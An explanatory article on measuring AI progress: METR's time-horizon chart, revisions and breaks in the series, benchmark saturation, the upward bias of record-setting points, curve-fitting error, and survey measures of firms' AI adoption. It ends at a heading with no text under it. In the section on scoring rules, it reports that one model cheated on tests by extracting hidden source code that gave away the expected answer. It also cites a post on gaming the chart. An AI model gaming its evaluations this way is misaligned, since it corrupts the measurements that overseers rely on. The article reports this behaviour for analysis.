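# Building trustworthy AI progress indicators from short, revised and broken data series

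## What AI progress indicators are and why their data are short, revised and broken

AI progress indicators are numbers published repeatedly to show how AI or its use changes over time. The best known is the time-horizon chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR first published the chart in March 2025. The height of each dot shows the length of software task, in hours of a human expert's time, that METR predicts one model will complete half the time. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

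The chart soon had readers far outside the field. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a tech world that sometimes seemed to be waiting for its next update. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reported that optimists cite the chart as evidence that machines with most human skills are close, people worried about AI safety cite it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives change strategy in response. The chart's tasks cover only programming and AI research.

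On 8 May 2026, fourteen months after the chart first appeared, METR added a notice to the chart's home page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, saying that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". A task suite is the fixed set of tasks used to test models. The longest tasks in METR's suite took people about 30 hours, and the best models had begun to finish some of them. METR introduced much longer tasks that November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes those capabilities as harder to measure.

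### Levels, growth rates and doubling times

The dated values of one indicator, in order, form a series. The level of a series is its value at a given date, say a time horizon of three hours in August 2025. Its growth rate is the proportion by which the level rises in a given time. Where that proportion stays steady, people usually quote the doubling time instead, which is how long the quantity takes to double. Here are four invented points with a doubling time of seven months:

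| Months since start | Time horizon | Rise since previous point | Base-2 logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | – | 0 |
| 7 | 2 hours | 1 hour | 1 |
| 14 | 4 hours | 2 hours | 2 |
| 21 | 8 hours | 4 hours | 3 |

On an ordinary axis, these points curve upward more and more steeply. A logarithmic axis gives every doubling the same height, as in the last column, so the points fall on a straight line. If H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D), where D is the doubling time, then log₂ H(t) = log₂ H₀ + t/D, a straight line with slope 1/D. With a doubling time of seven months, H grows by about 10% a month and multiplies by about 3.3 each year. With a doubling time of four months, it multiplies by 8 each year.

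The doubling time between two points is the number of months between them divided by the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of their values. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 3 hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon grew 45-fold, or about 5.5 doublings, in the 29 months between the releases, so it doubled about every 5.3 months.

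An error that multiplies every level by the same factor shifts the trend line on a log scale without changing its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. A series can therefore be reliable on growth even when its levels are poor. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error the size of the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, if METR happened to time stronger people on the harder tasks, the error would grow with task length and change the slope. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

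Whether progress follows a straight line also depends on the unit, so steady doubling in hours need not mean steady progress on another measure. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, let the difficulty of a task for AI vary more freely with the time it takes a person, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on the chart.

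Most of these charts are meant to follow the frontier, the best models available at a given date, but whether they do depends on which models the publisher managed to test. On its page, METR names three recent models for which it had no figure (Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5) and warns readers not to treat its reporting as a complete record.

### Capability and deployment

The time horizon is a capability indicator, meaning that it measures what models can do when tested. Another is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organization Epoch AI builds by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Deployment indicators measure what people do with AI, such as the share of firms that use it, the money they spend on chips, or the price they pay for a given amount of service. The two kinds of indicator can diverge for long periods. A firm may ignore a very capable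 model because of cost, law or habit, and a price cut can lead people to use a mediocre one widely.

Much of the public argument over METR's chart comes from reading a capability indicator as if it measured deployment. Tests on real work fall between the two, and the leading models look less impressive on them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that top Epoch's index. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons with success on the tasks that OpenAI and Google staff give their models. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

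Those ratios are somewhat uncertain. Naam derived the METR-style horizons from scores on Epoch's index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion, and employees don't delegate a fixed or random set of tasks. But the gap itself is hardly in doubt. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its own models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones, and that people disagree about how to interpret this.

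### Why the series are short

METR's chart begins with GPT-2, from 2019, and Nguyen and Fithian had 26 models when they redid the estimates in October 2026. By comparison, the United States has more than 300 quarterly figures for gross domestic product (GDP), going back to 1947.

Measuring more often would not help much, because a frontier series gains a point only when a company releases a better model. No one can go back and collect more history either, because there were few language models worth testing before 2019. Testing is also slow. METR runs each model six times on every task, about a thousand runs in all, which typically takes at least one or two weeks.

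With so few points, several trends fit the past about equally well but give different forecasts. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an example. In January 2026 the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra raised the median guess to 24 because the pace might recently have quickened. The choice of trend can change the forecast by much more than that, since thirteen months of growth from five hours gives 18 hours if the doubling time is seven months and 48 hours if it is four. Within weeks METR had put the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours.

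### Why publishers revise them

A revision is a change to a published value, and a vintage is the whole series as it stood on a given publication date. Adding a new model to a chart creates a new vintage without revising anything, while correcting the method can change every value at once.

METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February 2026. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes. Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as putting the model at about 14 and a half hours, but gives 12 hours in the body of the same article. Very likely one figure dates from before the correction and the other from after it. Anyone who compared a model measured in April with the February figure for Opus 4.6 would have counted METR's mistake as part of the difference between the models.

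More such changes are probably coming. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) estimates that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. ErnestScribbler finds that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47%. And when METR (2026) announced version 1.1 of its suite, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The other times were estimates, which real timings could change.

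Readers easily lose track of vintages. The founding paper has a later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which narrows the claim by adding "Software" to the title. Newsroom America, reporting on the November update, wrote that the original plot showed a doubling every four months, but the headline figure in March 2025 was seven months. Four months is closer to what later analyses found for models since 2024. Doubling every four months implies 8-fold growth a year, while doubling every seven months implies 3.3-fold growth.

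### Why they break

A series break is a point where values stop being comparable because the measurement changed. A survey series breaks when someone rewrites a question, as the US Census Bureau did with its question to firms about their use of AI. Test series break mostly because tests saturate, meaning the best models score too high for the test to distinguish them, and someone has to write a harder one.

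Lee follows this through MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9% when it came out, GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and GPT-4.1 got 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% without having seen the answers, and companies have stopped reporting results. A harder successor, Humanity's Last Exam, appeared in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. Joining the two tests into one series would show a drop from 90% to 13% in a year when AI improved.

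Time horizons have no maximum score, but they can still saturate, because METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it completes to estimate its horizon. Once a model solves some of the hardest tasks, little limits the estimate from above. For Claude Opus 4.6 the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Becker told Lee that a difference of one task could have moved the estimate to 8 hours or 20. A harder task suite fixes this but creates a break in the series. When METR moved to version 1.1, it did not retest models from before 2023, so it could not compare growth rates between the two versions over the whole period.

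*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, February 2026) measures how common saturation is across 60 text benchmarks. The benchmarks came from 61 reports by major developers, plus widely cited tests and some chosen to fill gaps. A team of 23 researchers recorded each one's age, size, format and authorship, along with the scores of its five best models. Akhtar and colleagues then tested whether the gap between first and fifth place was larger than chance would produce. They divide the gap by its standard error to get R, and define the saturation index as exp(−R²), which is near 1 when the leaders are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are well apart.

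Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, the threshold for high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five. The increase with age is not statistically significant on its own, but age and test size were the most consistent predictors in a joint regression. Keeping test questions private made no visible difference, but the sample had only four private benchmarks, too few to draw a conclusion. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

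The count of 29 depends on choices in the study's formula. The study replaces the number of questions n with its square root when computing the standard error, so that a few enormous tests do not dominate. For example, a benchmark might have 10,000 questions, with the top model scoring 92% and the fifth 90%. With the square root, the standard error of the gap is about 4 points, R is 0.49 and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 10,000 questions, the standard error is 0.4 points and the index is practically zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. The finding that larger tests saturate less also comes partly from the formula, since more questions shrink the standard error. And because the study takes the best score so far as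 the ceiling, a benchmark whose top models are bunched at a low score also counts as saturated, even though a better kind of model might score higher.

### What statistical agencies have

National statistics have the same problems, and agencies have routines for handling them. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes its estimate of each quarter's GDP three times, on dates it sets in advance, and users expect the figure to change. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of past vintages, so a researcher can look up the figures as they stood on a given date. When the US government redesigned its monthly employment survey, it ran the new questionnaire alongside the old one for eighteen months before switching in January 1994. Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union, marks breaks in its tables with a letter.

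METR does some of this. It publishes its code and data, shows the old version of the chart beside the new, and keeps a dated log of updates. But it updates "periodically", with no calendar and no promise to cover every important model, and the log's one-sentence entry for the 3 March correction does not give the size of the change. It would be unfair to expect a small nonprofit to match a government bureau, and many publishers of AI benchmarks do less.

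Fixed definitions are the hardest part of economic statistics to copy. A statistical agency can keep one method for years with little harm because the economy grows by only a few percent a year. METR announced version 1.1 of its task suite on 29 January 2026 and declared the suite's upper range unreliable on 8 May. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers decide at the outset when they will revise, extend or retire a test. To do that, designers need a definition of what the indicator counts that will outlast any particular set of tasks.

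## Defining what the indicator counts

A definition that can outlast its task suite is a short written specification that the publisher finalizes before collecting any data. The table shows its seven parts for METR's time horizon and for the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the US Census Bureau asks firms about AI every two weeks.

| Part | METR's time horizon | Census Bureau's AI question |
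|---|---|---|
| Concept | Length of software task a model can do unaided | Whether a business uses AI |
| Population | Public frontier language models | Private US businesses with employees, except farms |
| Tasks or uses covered | 228 self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Any business function (before November 2025, only producing goods or services) |
| Unit | Hours of a human expert's time | Percentage of firms |
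| Conditions | Tools chosen for each model, a limit on tokens and time, six runs per task, cheating scored as failure | Online form sent to one contact per company |
| Date | The model's release | The two weeks the question refers to |
| Frontier rule | Models that set a record when they came out | None needed |

*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which announced METR's current task suite, says that METR had described its principles for choosing tasks "in a variety of places", and that updating the suite showed how much the choice of tasks needed a definition.

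### Tasks, conditions, population and date

What the indicator counts depends most on the choice of tasks. Nguyen and Fithian write p(t) for the average probability, over some distribution of tasks, that a given model solves a task that takes humans time t. The time horizon at success rate q is the task length at which p(t) falls to q, or p⁻¹(q). A different mix of tasks gives a different curve, and so a different horizon for the same model.

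METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. On a set of 30 such tasks, ten of each sort, its success rate would be 50% if it succeeded on half of its attempts at the mixed ones. Replacing five of the tasks it always fails with five it always solves would raise the rate to 67%, with no change in the model.

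In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks to its suite, removed 15 and edited 53. GPT-5's estimated time horizon rose by 55%, that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. Some of the change is noise between runs, but METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

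The specification should fix the scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and passes its actions back and forth), the budget of tokens (the chunks of text the model reads and writes), and the reasoning effort (how long the model may think before it acts). Test conditions like these can change scores. When METR ran the same tasks on two testing systems, GPT-4o's score fell from 9.2 minutes on the first to 6.0 on the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The specification can require identical settings for every model or the best settings the tester can find for each. Identical settings are easier to reproduce, but they penalize a model that works best with other tools.

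Scoring rules can matter even more. METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its 50% horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures (its standard rule), 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The standard rule probably underestimates the horizon, since a model that cheats on a task might have solved it honestly.

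It is easier to settle which models to count and how to date them, but people often leave both vague. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, an online reference page, reports METR's estimate that the best public models of February and March 2026 had a horizon of about 12 hours, while the models companies kept for internal use were probably at 16 hours or more. Including the internal models would therefore have raised the frontier by at least a third. The choice of date matters too. Suppose horizons double every four months and companies release models three months after training ends. Dating each model by the end of training instead of by release moves the whole trend line three months earlier, which makes it about 1.7 times higher on any given date. The slope changes only if the delay grows or shrinks over time.

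### Hours of human work or an abstract scale

Readers immediately understand METR's unit, an hour of work, but it also misleads them. In a January 2026 note, METR listed misreadings of the unit, starting with the most common one, that a model with a five-hour horizon can work alone for five hours. Five hours is how long a person would take to do the task, and the model usually finishes much faster. Metavert makes this mistake in its opening lines, then gives the right definition a paragraph later.

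Software time horizons also do not carry over to other kinds of work. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that involve operating a computer by looking at its screen, partly because models are poor at processing visual input. A model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of three to eight minutes on those tasks.

The hours are also those of a skilled contractor who has never seen the project before. An engineer who knows the code would be quicker, and so would the best people at an AI company. The hours depend on the averaging method too. If two contractors take one hour and four hours, METR's geometric mean gives two hours, while the ordinary mean gives two and a half. METR estimates that switching to the ordinary mean would lengthen its task times by about 25%.

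A horizon of X hours does not mean that an AI can be given every job shorter than X. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR says it would need around 300 very different tasks in each band of length to measure a 99% horizon. Nobody has decided what very long horizons would mean. METR asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon could replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do the whole job with no feedback at all. METR's tasks involve no conversation with a human, so the question can't be answered from its data.

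The alternative is a scale with no outside unit, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. Nguyen and Fithian note that because Epoch does not tie its scale to anything external, it can combine many benchmarks, but the result is harder to interpret. As with temperature, someone has to choose the zero and the size of each unit. A ten-point gap can be meaningful, since it corresponds to a fixed change in the odds of solving a given question. Calling one score ten percent higher than another is meaningless, because moving the zero would change the percentage.

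Human hours are the better measure for a single field where people can be timed on the tasks. An abstract scale is better for following progress across many fields, or on tasks too long to time. A publisher can also fit an abstract scale and then convert it into hours, much as reading researchers have tied pupils' scores to the difficulty of texts. The conversion holds only where timed tasks support it.

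### The bias of a record-setting series

A chart of the frontier usually plots the highest estimate so far. This biases the chart upward, because the top-ranked model is usually both capable and overestimated by chance.

Suppose five models have the same true horizon, and each estimate has a 95% error of a factor of two either way, which is how METR has historically described its error bars. A factor of two is one doubling, and 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean, so the standard deviation is 1/1.96, or 0.51 doublings. The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. The highest of the five estimates is therefore too high by an average of 0.51 × 1.16 = 0.59 doublings, or a factor of about 1.5. If horizons double every four months, this error is equivalent to more than two months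 of progress.

However, these errors are not independent, because all five models attempt the same tasks. If METR has overestimated how long its hardest tasks take people, every model that solves them gains. An error that all the models share moves the whole group up or down without changing who comes first, so only the remaining error adds to the winner's luck. If the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the standard deviation that matters is 0.51 × √(1 − ρ). The average overstatement of the best model is then:

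| Equally able models | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.22 times | 1.15 times | 1.10 times |
| 5 | 1.51 times | 1.34 times | 1.23 times |
| 10 | 1.72 times | 1.47 times | 1.31 times |

METR says that the correlation makes comparisons between models somewhat more precise, but gives no figure for the correlation. A publisher could estimate it by repeatedly resampling the tasks at random and re-estimating every model on the same resampled set each time. METR resamples separately for each model, which gives a fair interval for one model but no information about the correlation. The shared error can still make estimates for the whole frontier too high or too low, but there is no reason to expect one direction over the other.

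The record's upward bias grows if more companies compete for the record or the error bars widen, and this makes the doubling time look shorter than it is. A constant bias would not change the doubling time. If the number of equal contenders rose from two to ten over three years, with independent errors, the bias would add half a doubling to nine real ones, and a true doubling time of 4 months would look like 3.8. Wider error bars have a larger effect. With an interval like the one for Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's data file as of October 2026, from 5 to 61 hours, the highest estimate among five equal models would be about double the true value.

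Opus 4.6 may be a case of this. It set the record at 12 hours in February 2026, well above two other new models in Metavert's copy of METR's data, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 6.4 hours and GPT-5.4 at 5.7. About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When METR left those out, most models' results moved by 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five public tasks on machine-learning research. METR thinks those scores are legitimate and that the model is good at such tasks, but much of its lead still depended on five of the 228 tasks.

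The publisher can avoid the bias by choosing frontier models without using their scores, for example by taking the newest flagship from each of the three largest developers, and plotting their average score, although this gives a lower line than the record. Alternatively, it can retest each record-holder on new tasks and plot only the second result, since luck on one set of tasks seldom repeats on another.

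### Models with no estimate

METR skips some models for lack of time. It gives priority to models whose tests inform its work on the risks of autonomous AI, tests others out of curiosity, and publishes an estimate only when it is confident in the result.

The gaps in 2026 were not random. GPT-5.6 Sol has no robust estimate because it cheated, and the suite could no longer measure the strongest models well. Random gaps would make a fitted trend less certain without biasing its slope. They would affect a record line more, because a missing record-holder delays the step until a later model passes the old record.

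Leaving out the highest estimates makes progress look slower than it is. For example, a publisher might withhold any estimate over 16 hours as unreliable. If five models came out four months apart, with true horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours and the same factor-of-two error, the fifth would appear only if its estimate was low, and the estimates that did appear would average about 12 hours. A line through the five points would then give a doubling time of 4.4 months instead of 4, and most models stronger than the fifth would be missing from the chart. METR took a better approach with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, publishing its estimate of about 17 hours with a warning.

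When Metavert checked on 6 October 2026, METR's latest entry was from 8 May. At METR's doubling time of 129 days since 2023, a frontier of 17 hours in April would have reached about 46 hours by October, so anyone who took the last data point as the current frontier probably underestimated it by a factor of two or three. The November update closed much of the gap. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update put recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, though on a suite with much longer tasks.

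A publisher that can't test every model can still list every model in its population and mark each one as measured, waiting, tested without a reliable result, or skipped. If a model is too strong for the test suite, a lower bound such as "at least 16 hours" is more useful than a blank.

### How many firms use AI?

Deployment indicators depend on the same decisions, and figures for late 2025 differ widely depending on how those decisions are made. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a research organization, reports the Census Bureau's figures. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, counts payments to AI providers in *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) gives the figure for workers.

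| Source | What counts as use | Who is counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, September 2025 | AI in producing goods or services | Firms | 10% |
| Census Bureau, November 2025 | AI in any business function | Firms | 17.3% |
| Worker surveys, roughly 2024 to 2026 | Using AI on the job | Workers | 35–40% |
| Ramp, December 2025 | Paying for AI | Ramp's business customers | 46.6% |

The two Census figures differ mainly in what counts as use. A firm that used AI only to write advertisements or sort invoices could truthfully answer no in September and yes in November. European data suggested that the wider definition would make a larger difference than it did. In the European Union, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is on average five times the share using it in production. The St. Louis Fed used that relationship to predict a rate of 34% for the United States in early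 2025, twice the actual figure that November.

Part of the gap between the Eurostat and Census Bureau figures may come from how each asks the question. Eurostat shows firms a list of eight technologies and asks about each, which helps them remember what they use, while the Census Bureau asks one general question with a few examples. When the Census Bureau ran longer questionnaires, it too found higher rates. Eurostat also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, but this explains little of the gap, because dropping those firms from the American data hardly changes the result.

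The count also depends on who answers the survey. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Census survey goes to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and that about 16% replied in its first months with AI questions. The bureau reweights the replies to match the country by state, sector and size, but this can't correct the estimate if AI users reply more or less often than similar firms. One person answers for the whole company. In tests of the questions, some respondents worked in finance or accounting and did not know the firm's technical plans. Respondents may also not know that the firm's software has AI built in.

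Respondents can tick "do not know", so the specification has to include a rule for counting those answers. If 17 firms in 100 say yes, 73 say no and 10 don't know, the rate is 17% with the last group in the denominator and 18.9% without it. Bonney and colleagues include the "do not know" answers, while researchers working with an older Census survey had left them out.

Ramp's figure comes from spending records, so it doesn't depend on memory. But Ramp's customers are firms that chose to manage their spending with a young software company, and such firms are probably quicker than most to buy AI. A firm counts even if it has only one small subscription. Ramp also misses free use, and says it probably undercounts firms that get Google's Gemini through their existing office software. The customer base pushes the figure up relative to the country as a whole and the omission of free use pushes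 it down, but Ramp's data alone can't show how large either effect is.

The same data can give very different AI adoption rates depending on how firms are weighted. If 90 firms have 5 employees each and 10 firms have 500, and 15% of the small firms and 40% of the large ones use AI, the adoption rate is 17.5% when each firm counts equally and 38% when firms are weighted by employment. The gap was smaller in the information sector in early 2024, when Bonney and colleagues found that 18.1% of firms used AI and that these firms employed 22.3% of the sector's workers.

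The Census figures still show 17% of firms using AI, against 35% or more of workers. For these figures, the St. Louis Fed's conclusion that the disconnect between firms and workers was mostly illusory is too strong, but there was no reason to expect the two rates to be equal. Weighting firms by employees does not make them equal either, because it counts everyone at a firm of 5,000 people even if only one team uses AI. An indicator of how many people work with AI has to come from a survey of workers.

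## Estimating one data point and its error

A survey rate such as the Census Bureau's 17.3% is a weighted share of replies. METR can't calculate a time horizon by counting, because no model solves every task up to some length and fails every longer one. Instead, it fits a curve to each model's successes and failures, and the horizon is one point on that curve. Errors in the curve's shape or in the human times used to measure task length therefore cause errors in the horizon.

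### From attempts to a time horizon

For each of its 228 tasks, METR needs a human completion time and a record of the model's attempts. Typically about four contractors try the task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. The model attempts every task several times, and an automatic check marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

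METR assumes that success follows a logistic curve. The chance p that the model succeeds on a task that takes people time t is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the model's 50% horizon and β is a slope that sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. For each model separately, METR finds the h and β that make the observed passes and fails most likely. The model's release date plays no part in the calculation.

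The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal (h/t)^β, so at t = h they are 1 to 1, which is a 50% chance. The length at which the model succeeds with some other probability q is h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β). For q = 80% this becomes h × (1/4)^(1/β). A model with a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 therefore has an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, the 80% horizon would be only 6 minutes:

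| Task length | Chance of success, slope 1 | Chance of success, slope 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 91% | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 80% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 20% | 30% |
| 10 hours | 9% | 20% |

METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% and 70 minutes at 80%, imply a slope of roughly 0.6, which is close to the lower slope.

The method works only if task length predicts success. With a slope of 0.2, a model with a one-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of 3.5 seconds, and neither figure would be very informative. Length predicts success on METR's software tasks, but not everywhere. METR (2026) notes that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should roughly track an engineer's hours.

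METR's tasks belong to 79 families of 1 to 20 similar tasks each. METR also divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks. Without the weights, a model that happened to be good at one large family would get too high a horizon.

### The confidence interval

METR calculates its 95% interval with a bootstrap, a method that estimates error by drawing new samples from the data already collected. It draws families at random, allowing repeats, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. It then draws tasks within each family and attempts within each task in the same way, recomputes the weights, fits the curve again and records the horizon. After many rounds, the middle 95% of the recorded horizons form the interval.

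METR draws families and tasks before attempts because a model's attempts at one task tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that across all 26 models, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts had the same result every time. The share would be about 60% if attempts were independent and had the success probabilities given by the fitted curves. This suggests that a model can either do a task reliably or not at all for most tasks.

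Repeating attempts at the same task adds little information. If six attempts always agreed, 1,368 attempts would give no more information than 228, and an interval that treated them as independent would be too narrow by a factor of √6, or about 2.4. METR's bootstrap avoids that mistake. To get a narrower interval, METR has to add tasks, especially long ones. Version 1.1 of the suite raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and METR reports much tighter intervals for recent models as a result.

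But a bootstrap only resamples METR's existing results. It can't show how a model would do on 40-hour tasks, because no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. It also treats every human time as exact and fits the same kind of curve in every round. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in the human times, the intervals widened by 14%. The squares of independent errors add, so a 14% widening means that the error in the human times was about half as large as the error METR already counted (√(1.14² − 1) = 0.55).

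### Testing the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026 Alexander Barry of METR tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Barry focused on Opus 4.6, then the strongest model on the chart, because it had solved so many of the long tasks that the data constrained its curve less than any other model's. After METR corrected the regularization mistake, its 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes, and the lower end of its 95% interval was about 5 hours.

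Opus 4.6 sometimes fails very easy tasks, which can distort the estimate of its horizon. With a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the logistic curve would give it a 99.9% chance of success on a one-minute task. A single failure there would count against the fit almost as much as ten failures on 12-hour tasks. Such failures push the fit toward a shallower slope, which makes them less improbable. A shallower curve also falls more slowly among the long tasks, where there are few results to constrain it, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length.

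Barry showed this by changing every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

Barry then tried about ten other ways of fitting the data, including curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. The 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 between them, and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. To compare the methods, Barry left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted each method to the rest, and checked its predictions for the missing family. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all models predicted best. Its estimate for Opus 4.6 is a little over 8 hours, about 30% below METR's headline figure. Estimating a separate slope for each model apparently adds more noise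 than information.

The choice of tasks mattered even more. When METR left out the public tasks, the estimate dropped to 7 hours 11 minutes, and five machine-learning tasks from a set called RE-Bench accounted for most of the drop. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On two others, the success rate rose from 25% to 100% and from 25% to 86%. The names of the RE-Bench tasks suggest that each is its own family, which would give it four times the weight of a task in a family of 16.

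In *How to game the METR plot* (2025), a LessWrong user called shash42 had already described this weakness, arguing that a model could gain a much longer horizon by getting the RE-Bench tasks right through luck or overfitting. If either explains part of the Opus 4.6 result, luck is more likely, because Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them.

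The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of about four. If an expert puts a task at 16 hours, its true length could easily be 4 hours or 64. Averaging four successful attempts reduces the factor of three to about 1.65.

Noise of this kind raises the estimates for the strongest models. The tasks with the longest labels have them partly because they are long and partly because someone was slow or an expert guessed too high, so most are probably shorter than labeled. A model that solves them appears to have solved longer tasks than it has. As a rough check, Barry capped all task lengths at 8 hours. The horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours, so a few greatly overestimated tasks can't be the main cause of the long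 horizons.

For a fuller correction, Barry used SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"). Barry added noise by multiplying the task lengths by further random errors of various sizes, refitted the curve to 200 altered datasets at each size, and measured how the horizon changed. Extending that relationship backwards gives an estimate for noise-free data. For Opus 4.6, adding as much noise again as the data already contain raises the horizon by about 57% on average, so removing the existing noise lowers it from 12 hours to 12/1.57, or about 7.6 hours. But the same amount of added noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes raised the horizon by 150%, so the right correction could be anything from zero to a 60% cut.

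The table shows Barry's results for Opus 4.6 in hours. Barry gives the corrected horizons and the percentage changes, which determine the uncorrected horizons to within about 0.2 hours.

| Curve | All tasks | All tasks, noise removed | Private tasks | Private tasks, noise removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes (METR's method) | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 |
| Logistic, success never above 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 5.2 |
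| Logistic, one slope for all models | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

Once Barry removes the noise, the curves agree to within about an hour, so much of the apparent effect of the curve comes from noise in the human times. The tasks still matter a great deal. All the figures lie in the lower part of METR's interval or at its bottom edge, which suggests that 12 hours was more likely too high than too low.

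Correcting for failed human attempts would raise the estimate. METR averages only the successful attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter because the people who would have taken longest often give up. Barry did not adjust for this. If ErnestScribbler's 28 to 47% increase for failed attempts and Barry's noise correction could simply be multiplied together, Opus 4.6 would end up at 10 to 11 hours, close to its original estimate. That result deserves little weight, but it shows that a publisher that makes only downward corrections may introduce its own bias.

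### Does the same multiple mean the same progress?

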